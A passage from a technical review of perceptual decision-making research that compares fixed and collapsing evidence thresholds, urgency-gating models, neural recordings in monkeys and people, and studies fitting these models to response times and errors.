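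This steep fall depends on the hard cases being almost impossible to judge. When the hard assets moved in the right direction on 52% or 55% of steps, the threshold fell only a little. At 60%, it did not fall at all during the first 50 observations. When the researchers mixed these 60% assets with very easy ones that moved in the right direction on 95% of steps, the best threshold rose from four to six. The chance of being right when stopping still declined, as it must by the argument from Bayes' rule.

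They explain this by comparing the best threshold for easy cases alone with the best one for hard cases alone. An adviser starts with a threshold suited to the mixture. The longer the decision takes, the more likely the case is to be hard, so the threshold moves towards the best one for hard cases, which may be lower or higher than the starting threshold.

The diffusion model has the same property. If all cases have the same drift rate v, the threshold that maximizes accuracy minus the cost of time satisfies sinh(2vb) + 2vb = v²/c, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With c = 0.1, this gives:

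| Drift rate of every case | Best threshold | Right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 99% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 94% | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.25 |

The best threshold is low for easy cases, because even a small lead is convincing, and for very hard cases, because a large lead would take too long to reach. It is highest for moderately difficult cases, where waiting for a larger lead is worthwhile. If someone faces a mixture of drift rates 2 and 0.2, their threshold should end up near 0.50. With a mixture of 2 and 1, it should end up near 1.34, so the person should require a larger lead as time passes.

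A person may also expect one answer before seeing any evidence. Malhotra and colleagues found that when the adviser knows the difficulty, this expectation shifts the two thresholds by a constant amount. If 70% of assets are rising, the best policy is to buy at a lead of four and sell at a lead of six. When half the assets move at random, the shift grows with time. Eventually the adviser should buy even if the evidence slightly favours selling, because a small lead after a long wait is less informative than the original expectation.

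The adviser could also skip an asset. If skipping led to a delay of 20 steps, compared with 150 after a recommendation, the best policy was to skip assets that had yielded little evidence after a long wait. With a delay of 40 steps, skipping was never worthwhile, because the threshold for recommending fell first. Skipping was also pointless when all assets were equally hard to judge, since the next one would take as much work.

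Malhotra and colleagues estimated the best thresholds for nine published experiments, most of which mixed several levels of difficulty. The thresholds were nearly flat in all nine, falling slightly in a few experiments that had many very hard displays. The researchers had to guess the drift rates by matching error rates, but the slopes were similar across a wide range of delays between trials. If these estimates are right, participants could have behaved optimally with nearly fixed thresholds, so a good fit for a fixed threshold in those experiments is poor evidence against the theory.

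It also makes the explanation by Drugowitsch and colleagues depend more on rising costs. Palmer's experiment was one of the nine, and its mix of difficulties gives a nearly flat threshold when observations have no cost. Drugowitsch and colleagues also concluded that a constant cost could not explain the behavior they saw. Any substantial fall in those observers' thresholds must therefore come from a cost that rises within a second or so, and the only evidence for that cost in their study is the behavior it is supposed to explain.

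### How much a falling threshold gains

Even where the best threshold falls with time, a fixed one may do nearly as well. In *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019) simulated a task in which two lights flash at random and a person decides which flashes more often. The person must answer within 30 observations, earning 1,000 points for a right answer and losing 500 for a wrong one. The points deducted for each observation rise from about 4 to about 37 in one version of the task and fall from about 37 to about 4 in the other.

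They tested 201 pairs of flash rates, ranging from easy to nearly impossible. For each pair, they compared the best possible changing threshold with the best fixed one. When costs rose, the best changing threshold fell throughout, and the fixed one earned at least 95% as much in 85% of the settings. When costs fell, the best changing threshold rose until shortly before the deadline, and the fixed one earned at least 95% as much in 95% of the settings. The results were similar when the simulated person knew the flash rates only roughly.

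The gap between falling and fixed thresholds was large when the task was quite hard and costs were rising. Evidence builds up slowly in a hard task, so many decisions last until costs are high, and a person with a fixed threshold keeps making observations that are no longer worth it. In the hardest settings the gap disappeared, because the best policy was to guess immediately, and a fixed threshold can be low enough to do that.

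Boehm and colleagues conclude that a fixed threshold may be a sensible default, but their simulations leave out two of the main reasons for a falling one. All trials within a setting were equally difficult, so elapsed time gave no information about difficulty. Each trial also lasted the same amount of time however early the person answered, so a quick decision did not bring the next reward sooner.

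A rough calculation suggests that a falling threshold would have little advantage over a fixed one even when cases vary in difficulty. With equal numbers of cases at drift rates of 2 and 0.2, and a penalty of 0.1 per unit of time, the best fixed threshold is about 0.85. It gives a net reward of 0.720 per decision, compared with 0.5 for guessing at once. Someone who knew in advance which cases were hard could use the best threshold for each kind and get 0.730. A falling threshold cannot beat that, because the person using it has to work out the difficulty as they go, so it can add at most 0.01. There is more room for improvement if the hard cases contain no signal at all, since the best fixed threshold then gives 0.681 and the ceiling is 0.717.

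Boehm and colleagues note that Malhotra's group found something similar for the mixtures in its experiments, where a wide range of slopes, including a flat one, yielded close to the maximum reward. With differences this small, someone learning by trial and error would have to make a great many decisions to notice that a falling threshold was better.

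## The case for an urgency signal

The neuroscientists Paul Cisek, David Thura and Matthew Carland agree that people should require less evidence as time passes, but they doubt that people add up evidence over long periods. In the urgency-gating model, which Cisek and two co-workers proposed in 2009, the brain keeps only a brief, smoothed record of what the evidence currently favors. A signal that grows with time amplifies this record until it is strong enough to trigger a response.

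The growing signal has much the same effect as a falling threshold. The short memory departs further from the diffusion model, and Cisek's group defends it with two arguments.

### Why a long memory can be a handicap

The diffusion model assumes that the evidence keeps favoring the same option throughout a decision. Cisek (2023), in *The neural mechanisms of dynamic decisions*, objects that the world outside the laboratory is always changing, and that a running total of the evidence is slow to reflect the change. Suppose the evidence favors option A at a rate of 1 for two seconds and then favors option B at the same rate. Ignoring noise, the total climbs to 2 and takes two more seconds to return to zero. Until then, the person still leans towards A, although the new evidence favors B. *Time-adaptive modulation of evidence evaluation in rat posterior parietal cortex* (2025) likewise argues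 that recent evidence deserves more weight in unstable environments.

Cisek's other argument is that later evidence often repeats what came before. A second copy of the same newspaper contains no further news, and a second look at an unchanging picture may add little to the first. Wald's test treats each sample as separate information. When samples overlap, the correct quantity to add for sample k is

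log [ p(eₖ | A, e₁ … eₖ₋₁) / p(eₖ | B, e₁ … eₖ₋₁) ]

This compares how well A and B predict the new sample, given all the earlier ones. If the earlier samples already determine the new one, both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the person should ignore the new sample.

The brain could hardly calculate all these probabilities, so Cisek suggests approximating the new information in a sample as its difference from the previous sample. Adding up the differences (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + … cancels everything except the first and last terms. A person who accumulates only what is new therefore ends up with the current evidence, and needs just enough smoothing to remove rapid noise.

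This argument depends on the assumption that later samples are redundant. That assumption is more plausible for a photograph than for a patch of random dots, where every frame adds new noise and looking longer helps to average it out.

### The urgency-gating equations

The model has three parts:

τ dx/dt = E(t) − x(t)

y(t) = u(t) x(t)

respond when y(t) reaches +c or −c

Here E(t) is the noisy evidence at time t, and x(t) is a smoothed version of it. The first equation is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and removes fast ones. It moves x towards the current evidence at a speed set by the time constant τ. The urgency signal u(t) multiplies x and grows with time, usually linearly. The level c stays constant.

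Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) simulated the model in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, using steps of 10 milliseconds and a time constant of 100 milliseconds. At each step, the new value of x is ten elevenths of its old value plus one eleventh of the new evidence. They set urgency equal to the time since the evidence began, so urgency starts at zero and doubles between half a second and one second.

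Leak is the loss of earlier evidence from x. Evidence of age s keeps exp(−s/τ) of its original weight, where τ is the time constant. Cisek puts τ at 100 to 250 milliseconds and uses 167 milliseconds to fit one set of experiments.

| Age of the evidence | Weight left, τ = 100 ms | Weight left, τ = 167 ms | Weight left, τ = 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 37% | 55% | 67% |
| 200 ms | 14% | 30% | 45% |
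| 500 ms | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 second | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |

With a time constant of 167 milliseconds, the person in the earlier example would start leaning towards B 116 milliseconds after the evidence changed, instead of two seconds after.

Filtering lowers accuracy when the evidence does not change. If noise has a variance of 1 per second, as in the diffusion model, the smoothed evidence is never more reliable than a running total over a period of 2τ, or a third of a second. Someone with a drift rate of 1 who has to answer at an arbitrary moment would be right about 72% of the time, however long they had been watching. With a perfect memory, they would be right 84% of the time after one second and 92% after two. They could do better with the filter by waiting for an unusually strong reading, but they would still discard useful evidence.

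### Why urgency has to grow

Without noise, the smoothed evidence rises to the drift rate v and stays there. If v is below c, the person never answers. A growing urgency signal prevents this. With u(t) = t, the product y(t) is vt, which reaches c at time c/v.

Without noise, the running total in a diffusion model is also vt. Adding up evidence of 0.5 for four seconds gives 2, and so does multiplying 0.5 by four. When the evidence is constant, a steady rise towards a response could therefore come from accumulation or from urgency. In *The urge to decide and act*, Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019) point out that almost all the studies supporting the diffusion model used constant evidence, so they think these studies also fit urgency gating.

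Proponents of an urgency signal, like defenders of a falling threshold, justify growing urgency by its effect on reward rate. They compare deliberating to feeding in a patch of food, which an animal should leave once it gains too little by staying. By the same reasoning, there is a best time to stop deliberating. Suppose moving and waiting take three seconds per decision, and each response subtracts 30% of the value of a correct answer from the reward. If accuracy after t seconds of deliberation is Φ(v√t), reward rate peaks at 0.55 seconds for an easy case with v = 2, when accuracy is 93%. For a harder case with v = 1, it peaks at 0.9 seconds, when accuracy is 83%.

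Someone who lowers their standard from 93% to 83% over that period would stop at about the right time in both cases. But this does not work for every mixture. With v = 0.5, the peak comes slightly earlier again, after 0.84 seconds at 68%, so no single falling standard passes through all three points.

### Rewriting urgency as a falling threshold

Suppose the brain does keep a full running total x and multiplies it by urgency, u(t). The person responds when u(t)x reaches a fixed level c, which is the same as responding when x reaches c/u(t). A growing urgency signal with a fixed response level is therefore equivalent to a falling threshold on x. If the brain adds urgency instead, the person responds when x + u(t) reaches c, so the threshold on x is c − u(t).

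With u(t) = 1 + t and c = 4, the evidence needed for a response is:

| Time | Urgency multiplies the total: 4/(1 + t) | Urgency adds to the total: 3 − t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Any falling threshold is equivalent to a fixed threshold with an urgency signal. A threshold that falls exponentially matches multiplying the evidence by a signal that grows exponentially, and one that falls linearly matches adding a signal that grows at a steady rate. Choices and response times cannot show which version the brain uses, because the person gives the same answer at the same moment in both.

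Additive urgency requires a small change to the diffusion model, because adding a positive number to a single total would push it towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. Theorists therefore use two totals, x for one option and −x for the other, and add the same urgency to both. The first total to reach the threshold c determines the choice. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025), for example, urgency is zero until a certain time and then grows linearly. This is equivalent to a threshold that stays constant until that time and then falls linearly.

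The two forms also give different results in a tie. If x is exactly zero, multiplying it by any amount of urgency still gives zero, so the person keeps waiting until noise breaks the tie. If urgency is added to two tied totals instead, both eventually reach the response level and the person has to guess, which happens at time 3 in the table.

The name "urgency gating" can refer to different models. In their review of monkey and human studies, Boehm and colleagues use it for a model that multiplies the accumulated evidence by urgency. If that evidence is a full running total, this is a diffusion model with a falling threshold. In Cisek's version, urgency multiplies evidence that has mostly leaked away.

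### Multiplying the evidence before adding it up

The translation fails if urgency multiplies each new piece of evidence before it joins the total. The total y then changes by

dy = u(t)(v dt + dW)

With u(t) = 1 + t, evidence arriving at time 3 counts four times as much as evidence arriving at the start. Its noise is also four times as large, so the extra weight does not make it more reliable.

Two people might each have a lead of x = 1 after two units of time. The first built it up at a steady rate during the first unit, and the second did so during the second unit. If urgency multiplies the running total, both have a value of 3 × 1 = 3. If urgency multiplies the evidence as it arrives, the first person has 1.5 and the second has 2.5, so with a response level of 2, only the second would have answered. No threshold on x could reproduce this, because x is 1 for both.

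The difference comes from what happens to old evidence. When urgency multiplies the total, the change over a short time is

d(ux) = u dx + x du

The last term raises the weight of all the evidence accumulated so far, so old and new evidence always count equally. Multiplying each piece of evidence only when it arrives omits that term, so old evidence keeps the low weight it had at the start.

Uneven weights waste information when every moment is equally informative. After four units of time with u(t) = 1 + t, the weighted total has an average of 12v and noise of about 6.4, which makes it as reliable as an evenly weighted total after 3.5 units. As decisions get very long, the loss approaches a quarter of the evidence. This is small compared with the loss from a filter that discards nearly everything within a second.

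Cisek's model smooths the evidence before multiplying it by the urgency signal, so it is equivalent to comparing the smoothed evidence, x, with a threshold that falls as c/u(t). But the noise in x never averages out. With a time constant of 167 milliseconds and the noise level used above, x typically strays about 1.7 to either side of its average. Once the threshold has fallen into that range, a chance fluctuation will soon trigger a response. Evans and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because it makes very slow responses rare and late responses close to random.

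### The disagreement about memory

Two properties are enough to separate the main models: how long evidence lasts, and whether urgency grows.

| | Constant urgency | Growing urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lasts for the whole decision | Diffusion model with a fixed threshold | Diffusion model with a falling threshold |
| Evidence leaks away quickly | Leaky accumulation to a fixed threshold | Urgency gating |

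Carland and colleagues describe their model and the standard diffusion model as opposite corners of this space, with many possible models between them. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (2014) similarly identifies the length of the time constant as the main difference between urgency gating and a leaky accumulator with a falling threshold.

Cisek's group and the defenders of a falling threshold mostly agree on how time affects the amount of evidence a person requires. They disagree about whether evidence from a second ago still counts. Suppose the evidence strongly favors A for one second and is then balanced for another second. Someone who retains all the evidence will choose A once the threshold falls to the level of that early lead. If the evidence instead decays with a time constant of 167 milliseconds, 99.7% of the lead is gone by the end of the balanced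 second, and the person will choose almost at random. Experiments in which the evidence changes during a decision can test this disagreement directly, whereas findings that urgency grows support both sides equally.

### Urgency in the monkey brain

Much of the brain evidence comes from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain that helps plan eye movements. When a monkey judges moving dots and answers by looking at a target, some LIP neurons fire faster as evidence for their target builds up. Shortly before the eye movement, they reach about the same firing rate whether the decision was quick or slow.

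Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, recorded 70 LIP neurons in two monkeys. In some sessions, the monkeys got a reward immediately after a correct answer. In others, the reward came no sooner than 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared, so they gained nothing by answering earlier. They took about 160 to 180 milliseconds longer in these sessions and made fewer errors. A fixed-threshold model fitted to their behavior required 43% less evidence for a decision when rewards were immediate.

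The neurons reached the same firing rate in the fast and slow sessions, which suggests that the monkeys had not lowered the rate that triggers a response. To find out what had changed, the researchers averaged the activity over every strength and direction of motion, which cancels out the effect of the evidence. The remaining activity was higher in the fast sessions and grew with time in both kinds of session. In one monkey the difference was present before the dots appeared, and in the other it emerged about 100 milliseconds after they appeared.

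The researchers then used these measured signals to set the falling threshold of a diffusion model. They fitted three parameters and kept them the same for fast and slow sessions, so only the neural recordings could account for differences between the two session types. The model explained 99% of the variation in one monkey's accuracy and average response times and 97% in the other's. It fit much worse with only the initial difference in firing than with only the part that grew with time. For one monkey, the growing part alone fit almost as well as the full signal.

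This is the best evidence that such a signal could control when an animal stops. But accuracy and average response times are a limited test of a model. The researchers also recorded different neurons in fast and slow sessions, so they had to assume that the two samples were comparable.

Their results fit addition better than multiplication. If urgency multiplied the evidence, stronger motion should have sped up the rise in firing more in the fast sessions. Firing did rise faster overall in those sessions, but the effect of stronger motion was about the same in both types of session. With 35 neurons in each condition, they could have missed a modest difference. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis studied people in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (2016), and they favor a form of multiplication in which the brain becomes more responsive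 to all its inputs.

Cisek and Thura looked for urgency in two areas that control arm movements, the dorsal premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex. Their monkeys did a task in which the experimenters knew exactly how much evidence was on the screen, so they could pick out moments when the evidence was evenly balanced. Activity at those moments was higher the later they occurred. Holding the visible evidence at zero isolates urgency more cleanly than averaging over left and right, which can hide evidence that happens to favor the animal's choice.

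Carland and colleagues suggest that urgency may cause most of the rising neural activity that other researchers have interpreted as evidence accumulation. They note that neurons can show this rise when there is no real evidence to accumulate. The rise is weaker or absent if the experimenter decides when the animal must respond, or if the animal does not yet know which movement to make.

These observations fit urgency well but do not exclude accumulation. Even without evidence, a diffusion process wanders at random until it hits a threshold. If researchers average only the trials on which the animal chose a neuron's target, they select the trials on which noise pushed that neuron's activity upwards, so the average will rise. Also, an animal that does not yet know which movement to make might accumulate evidence elsewhere in the brain.

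### Urgency in the human brain

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they mostly use electrodes on the scalp. As a person prepares to move one hand, brain waves of about 14 to 30 cycles per second weaken over the motor cortex on the opposite side. The drop on each side tracks, moment by moment, how close the opposite hand is to responding.

In *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions*, 17 people judged the direction of moving dots under a tight deadline. Before the dots appeared, colored arrows showed which direction would earn 30 points for a right answer and which would earn 10. Recordings showed that people began preparing both hands to respond before there was any motion to judge. Preparation for the 10-point response started later than for the 30-point response but rose more steeply in 14 of the 17 people. Preparation of the responding hand had reached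 nearly the same level when it moved, regardless of how strong the motion was.

The build-up began before the dots appeared, so it could not have come from evidence about their motion. The researchers treat it as additive urgency that continues once the evidence arrives. The same pattern in an earlier experiment changed with speed pressure, so it was not an automatic reaction to the arrows. But these participants knew exactly when the dots would appear and had very little time to respond. Preparing for a predictable event is different from growing impatient with a long decision, even if both weaken the same brain waves.

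Urgency seems to act more on preparing a movement than on representing the evidence. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2026) contrasts motor preparation signals, which respond to urgency and time limits, with a brain wave over the top of the head that also builds up during decisions but does not respond to either. However, in *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Steinemann, O'Connell and Kelly (2018) recorded from several stages between seeing a stimulus and moving a muscle, and found that speed pressure had distinct effects at different stages. A single urgency signal may therefore be too simple an account of hurrying.

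### Newer recordings of when and what to decide

In an ordinary experiment, one movement shows both that the animal has decided and what it has chosen. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Their two monkeys first looked at a blue target to end the display, and later looked at one of two red targets to report the direction of motion. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions.

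Largely separate groups of neurons carried information about when a monkey would stop and what it would choose. The activity patterns that predicted each were almost unrelated, with an average similarity below 0.02 in both animals on a scale where 0 means no similarity and 1 means identical patterns. The stopping signal rose more steeply before quick decisions, whichever direction the monkey later reported.

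The stopping signal seems to reflect how much evidence the animal has, although it resembles an urgency signal because it rises towards a response without indicating a direction. Chance fluctuations in the choice signal predicted later fluctuations in the stopping signal, starting 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared. A model in which the monkeys accumulated evidence to falling thresholds also fitted their behavior much better than one in which they simply stopped at a preset time. Averaging the stopping signal over both directions would make it look independent of evidence.

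*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons at once as rats added up clicks. At first, the clicks drove most of the activity. The neurons then switched abruptly to a pattern that unfolded largely on its own, and later clicks no longer affected the choice. The timing of the switch varied widely between trials. Some of the rise in neural activity before a response may therefore happen after the animal has decided, and a researcher who attributed all of it to urgency would overestimate how far the threshold had fallen.

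The source of urgency is unclear. Carland and colleagues propose that it comes from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select and energize movements. In *Distinct involvements of the subthalamic nucleus subpopulations in reward-biased decision-making in monkeys*, Branam, Gold and Ding (2026) found three groups of neurons in one of these structures, the subthalamic nucleus, with different links to the evidence total, changes in the threshold and processes outside the decision. This fits the proposal, but a link between neural activity and a fitted threshold does not show that the neurons cause the threshold to change.

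### From neural activity to a decision rule

If researchers found that urgency always grew while the response level stayed constant, they would learn how the brain lowers the amount of evidence it needs, but the person's decision rule would be the same as if the response level itself had fallen. This is why *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* (2018) treats urgency signals as a mechanism for a falling threshold rather than an alternative to one.

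Even a constant final firing rate is hard to interpret, because nobody knows which neurons end a decision. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen take the steady level in LIP as a sign of a threshold that another part of the brain may apply. If neurons there required a stronger input as time passed, urgency could grow in LIP while the person's evidence threshold stayed flat.

To infer the amount of evidence from a firing rate, researchers also need a model of how the brain stores evidence. Hanks and his colleagues assumed perfect accumulation when they fitted their monkeys' behavior. Cisek's group would put the same rising activity into a model with a short memory and get a different estimate of how much evidence the animal had when it stopped deliberating.

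## What response times and errors say about the threshold

In most experiments, researchers can infer a threshold only from answers and response times. As *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* notes, they do this by fitting models with constant and changing thresholds to the same data. The models make different predictions about how accurate slow answers will be and how many answers will be very slow.

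### Accuracy among early and late responses

Suppose every case has the same drift rate v, and the thresholds at time t are +b(t) and −b(t). Take any path of the evidence that first reaches a threshold at time t and ends at +b(t), which gives the right answer. Its mirror image ends at −b(t) at the same moment and gives the wrong answer. If the evidence were pure noise, the two paths would be equally likely. The drift multiplies their probabilities by the same factors as with a fixed threshold, exp(vb(t) − v²t/2) and exp(−vb(t) − v²t/2). Dividing one by the other cancels the v²t/2 terms, so right answers at time t outnumber wrong ones by exp(2vb(t)) to 1:

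accuracy at time t = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v b(t)))

Response time affects accuracy only through the threshold, b. With v = 1 and b fixed at 1, 88% of answers are right at every response time. If the threshold falls, accuracy falls with it, to 73% when b is 0.5.

The formula can also be used to infer changes in the threshold from accuracy. The logarithm of the odds of being right is 2vb(t), so it is proportional to the threshold if v is constant. An accuracy of 88% means odds of 7.4 to 1, and 73% means odds of 2.7 to 1. The logarithms of these odds are 2 and 1, so if accuracy falls from 88% to 73%, the threshold has halved. An experimenter could work this out without knowing the value of v.

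Urgency gating also predicts that accuracy declines with response time, because weaker smoothed evidence is enough to trigger a late response. Accuracy by response time therefore cannot distinguish urgency gating from a falling threshold.

Mixing cases of different difficulty makes the test invalid. In the earlier mixture of drift rates 2 and 0.5, the log odds fell from 2.2 at 0.25 units of time to 1.1 at 2 units. The formula would therefore indicate that the threshold had halved, although it was fixed.

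Analyzing each difficulty separately is only a partial cure, because the drift rate may also vary among trials that look equally hard. Suppose it follows a bell curve with mean v and variance η², and the threshold is fixed at b. Averaging the two factors above over the bell curve gives

accuracy at time t = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb / (1 + η²t)))

Accuracy falls with response time in exactly the same way whether the threshold is fixed at b and the drift rate varies between trials, with mean v and variance η², or the drift rate is constant at v and the threshold falls as b/(1 + η²t). With v, b and η² all equal to 1, the earliest answers are 88% accurate in both cases, those after one unit of time 73%, and those after four units 60%. Adding easier and harder displays does not distinguish the two explanations if η² is the same for all of them, because the match holds for every average drift rate.

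If the starting point of evidence accumulation varies from trial to trial, the quickest answers include extra errors. These could hide a decline in accuracy among slower answers, so a collapsing threshold could be mistaken for a fixed one.

### The tail of slow responses

A falling threshold and a varying drift rate can produce the same accuracy, but they have different effects on the slowest responses. With a fixed threshold and a constant drift rate, the chance of deciding in the next moment settles down as time passes. Among decisions that are still open, it approaches a rate of

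v²/2 + π²/(8b²)

per unit of time. With v = 1 and b = 1 the rate is 1.73, so about 18% of the decisions still open at a late time remain open one unit later. With b = 0.5 the rate is 5.4, and fewer than 1% remain open. A threshold that falls substantially during the decision therefore cuts off the tail of slow responses and makes the distribution of response times more symmetrical.

Varying drift rates lengthen the tail in this example because decisions with a drift rate near zero take a long time. The table compares the three explanations, using an average drift rate of 1, a starting threshold of 1, and the falling threshold that gives the same accuracy as the varying drift rate.

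| Explanation | Accuracy after one unit of time | Decisions longer than four units |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, constant drift rate | 88% | 0.14% |
| Fixed threshold, varying drift rate | 73% | 0.28% |
| Falling threshold, constant drift rate | 73% | almost none |

Response times and errors together can in principle show whether the threshold falls during a decision, but the models' predictions differ only in a handful of very slow responses, and a few lapses of attention could produce as many. A threshold that falls gently would also leave most of these slow responses in place. Researchers therefore fit each model to the full distributions of correct and incorrect response times and compare how well each fits overall.

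### Comparisons of fitted models

Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues made the first large comparison of fixed and falling thresholds in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*. They used nine data sets from humans and monkeys doing three kinds of task, and fitted three models to them. The standard model had a fixed threshold and trial-to-trial variability. In the other two, the threshold fell along a Weibull curve. One of these kept the variability, and the other dropped it because a falling threshold might make it unnecessary.

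The fixed threshold fitted better overall, but the result differed between species. *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds*, an unpublished comment by Bornstein and Shvartsman (2015), describes the difference. When both models included variability, the fixed threshold fitted most of the humans better and the falling threshold fitted most of the monkeys better. When the falling-threshold model had no variability, each model fitted half of the monkeys better, and the fixed threshold still fitted most of the humans better, though by a smaller majority.

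*Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model*, by Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith, focuses on people. It covers four new experiments in which people judged quantities and two published experiments on moving dots. The Bayesian information criterion favored the fixed threshold in all six, but it penalizes every parameter equally, whether or not the parameter makes the model more flexible. The researchers therefore used a second method that measures flexibility directly. They fitted both models to the real data, used each fitted model to generate many artificial data sets, and then fitted both models to all of these. The artificial data show how large an advantage the falling threshold has when it generated the data, and how large an advantage it gets merely by being flexible. The researchers then checked which of these the advantage in the real data resembled.

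By this method, five of the six experiments favored a fixed threshold or one that fell negligibly. The best-fitting falling thresholds were nearly flat and produced response-time distributions of the same shape as the fixed threshold did. The fitted fall was too slight to shorten the tail, so the tail could not have helped much to distinguish the two in these experiments.

Smith and Ratcliff (2021), in *Modeling evidence accumulation decision processes using integral equations*, tested both urgency gating and falling thresholds. One of their data sets came from 19 college-aged and 19 older people who judged whether a grid held more or fewer than 50 dots. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* reports that the number of dots ranged from 31 to 70 and that the instructions stressed speed on half the trials and accuracy on the other half. The dots did not change during a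 decision. On data of this kind, neither urgency gating nor falling thresholds improved on the standard model with varying drift rates.

The clearest result in the other direction is in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds* (Palestro and colleagues, 2018), which reports strong evidence for falling thresholds. Participants judged moving dots, and the strength of the motion varied. On some trials they answered when they were ready, and on others they had to answer when the experimenter told them to. The two kinds of trial were mixed together.

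This design leaves less room for varying drift rates to be mistaken for a falling threshold. Because the experimenter chooses when people answer, accuracy depends mainly on how quickly evidence builds up. With a constant drift rate of 1, someone forced to answer after four units of time would be right 98% of the time, and accuracy would keep rising towards 100% with longer viewing. If drift rates have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, accuracy is 81% after four units and never rises above 84%, because on some trials the evidence favours the wrong answer however long the person looks. The inference is weaker if people decide early and ignore the rest of the display while they wait for the signal.

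Palestro and colleagues suggest that people adopted a falling threshold to cope with the mixture of rules and motion strengths. Someone whom the experimenter may interrupt at any moment is in much the same position as someone facing an uncertain deadline, and Frazier and Yu proved that a falling threshold is optimal under such a deadline. The threshold may therefore have fallen in Palestro and colleagues' study because the task gave people a reason to hurry as time passed, so the result need not conflict with the others.

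Most of the experiments that favored the fixed threshold gave people little reason to lower it, because the best threshold for their mixes of difficulty is almost flat. Bornstein and Shvartsman wanted a comparison restricted to tasks where a falling threshold is best in theory, such as those with uncertain deadlines or unannounced changes in difficulty. As Malhotra and colleagues note, the two human comparisons, by Hawkins's group and Voskuilen's group, both used an experiment by Ratcliff and Gail McKoon with six strengths of motion, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

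A fixed threshold has generally fit response times and errors better than a collapsing one when people with little practice judge displays that do not change. This is much weaker evidence about people who face a deadline or have made the same kind of decision thousands of times.

### Practice, delayed rewards and the gap between species

Boehm and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Hawkins's comparison, illustrate its results with two data sets from monkeys and two from people, and the falling thresholds do not divide by species. In one data set from each species, the fitted threshold fell well below the fixed one, and models with a changing threshold fitted better. In the other two, the fitted threshold hardly fell. Boehm and colleagues link the falling thresholds to long practice and to delays between the start of a trial and the reward.

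Optimal decision theory suggests why a delayed reward could matter. Suppose a correct answer brings no reward until one second after the dots appear. During that second, answering sooner doesn't bring the reward sooner, so a person or animal can wait for strong evidence. After that, every moment of deliberation postpones the reward, so the best threshold should start high and then drop. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the monkeys studied by Drugowitsch and colleagues gave 92% of its answers before the earliest possible reward.

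Practice could matter because a good threshold is hard to find. Bornstein and Shvartsman cite an argument by the psychologist Rani Moran that a task like this has so many possible settings that finding the best ones probably takes extensive learning and feedback. A beginner would use a constant threshold and learn when to lower it only with extensive practice.

A comparison of two experiments fits this account. The falling threshold better fitted the observers in Palmer, Huk and Shadlen's experiment, who had trained extensively beforehand. When Hawkins and his colleagues repeated the experiment without the long training, the fixed threshold fitted their participants better. The two experiments tested different people, though, and Palmer's had only six.

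Even if practice made the difference, it may have taught Palmer's observers a habit other than the best policy. The best threshold for their task was nearly flat unless watching the dots became more burdensome over time.

A more mundane explanation is that practiced subjects usually provide more data. Suppose a model with a slightly falling threshold makes each decision 0.5% more probable, on average, than a fixed-threshold model does, but has one extra parameter. After 500 decisions, the falling threshold makes the data 12 times as probable, but the Bayesian information criterion requires a factor of 22, so the fixed threshold scores better. After 5,000 decisions, the falling threshold makes the data tens of billions of times as probable, and the required factor is only 71. A monkey and a person with identical thresholds could therefore be classified differently because the monkey made more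 decisions.

Monkeys and human volunteers also differ in several ways at once. The monkeys have had far more practice, each reward depends on their answer, and in some experiments the reward comes only after a minimum time. Reanalyzing old data cannot separate these influences, but an experimenter could by training the same people for weeks and changing the timing of rewards for half of them.

### Evidence that changes strength or form

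The drift rate may also change within a decision, because the visual system takes time to form a usable picture of a display, and this change can be mistaken for a falling threshold. In *Vision for the blind*, Smith and Lilburn (2020) simulated a person with a fixed threshold whose evidence grew stronger during each trial, then fitted models that wrongly assumed a constant drift rate.

When the models had no trial-to-trial variability, the falling threshold fitted better in every simulation. When non-decision time could vary by around 200 milliseconds from trial to trial, the fixed threshold tended to fit better. Neither model included the change in the evidence, so each fit compensated by adjusting whichever parameter was free to vary. A researcher's seemingly unrelated decision about whether non-decision time varies could therefore determine whether people appear impatient.

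The models may also be wrong about what people add up. Zhang and colleagues showed that when each option has its own running total and a constant threshold, the threshold on the difference between the totals can appear to fall. *Differences in Evidence Representations Give Rise to the Illusion of Collapsing Choice Boundaries* extends this with simulations and new analyses of three behavioral data sets. When separate totals generate the data, fits of the diffusion model systematically favor a falling threshold, even though the true thresholds are constant. The mismatch also distorts comparisons between conditions, so a change in drift rate can look like a change in threshold. Under fairly common models and designs, it may be hard to tell whether a threshold falls at all.

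If people do keep separate totals, the threshold is constant, as defenders of the standard model claim, but it belongs to a different model.

### Assumptions about the threshold's shape

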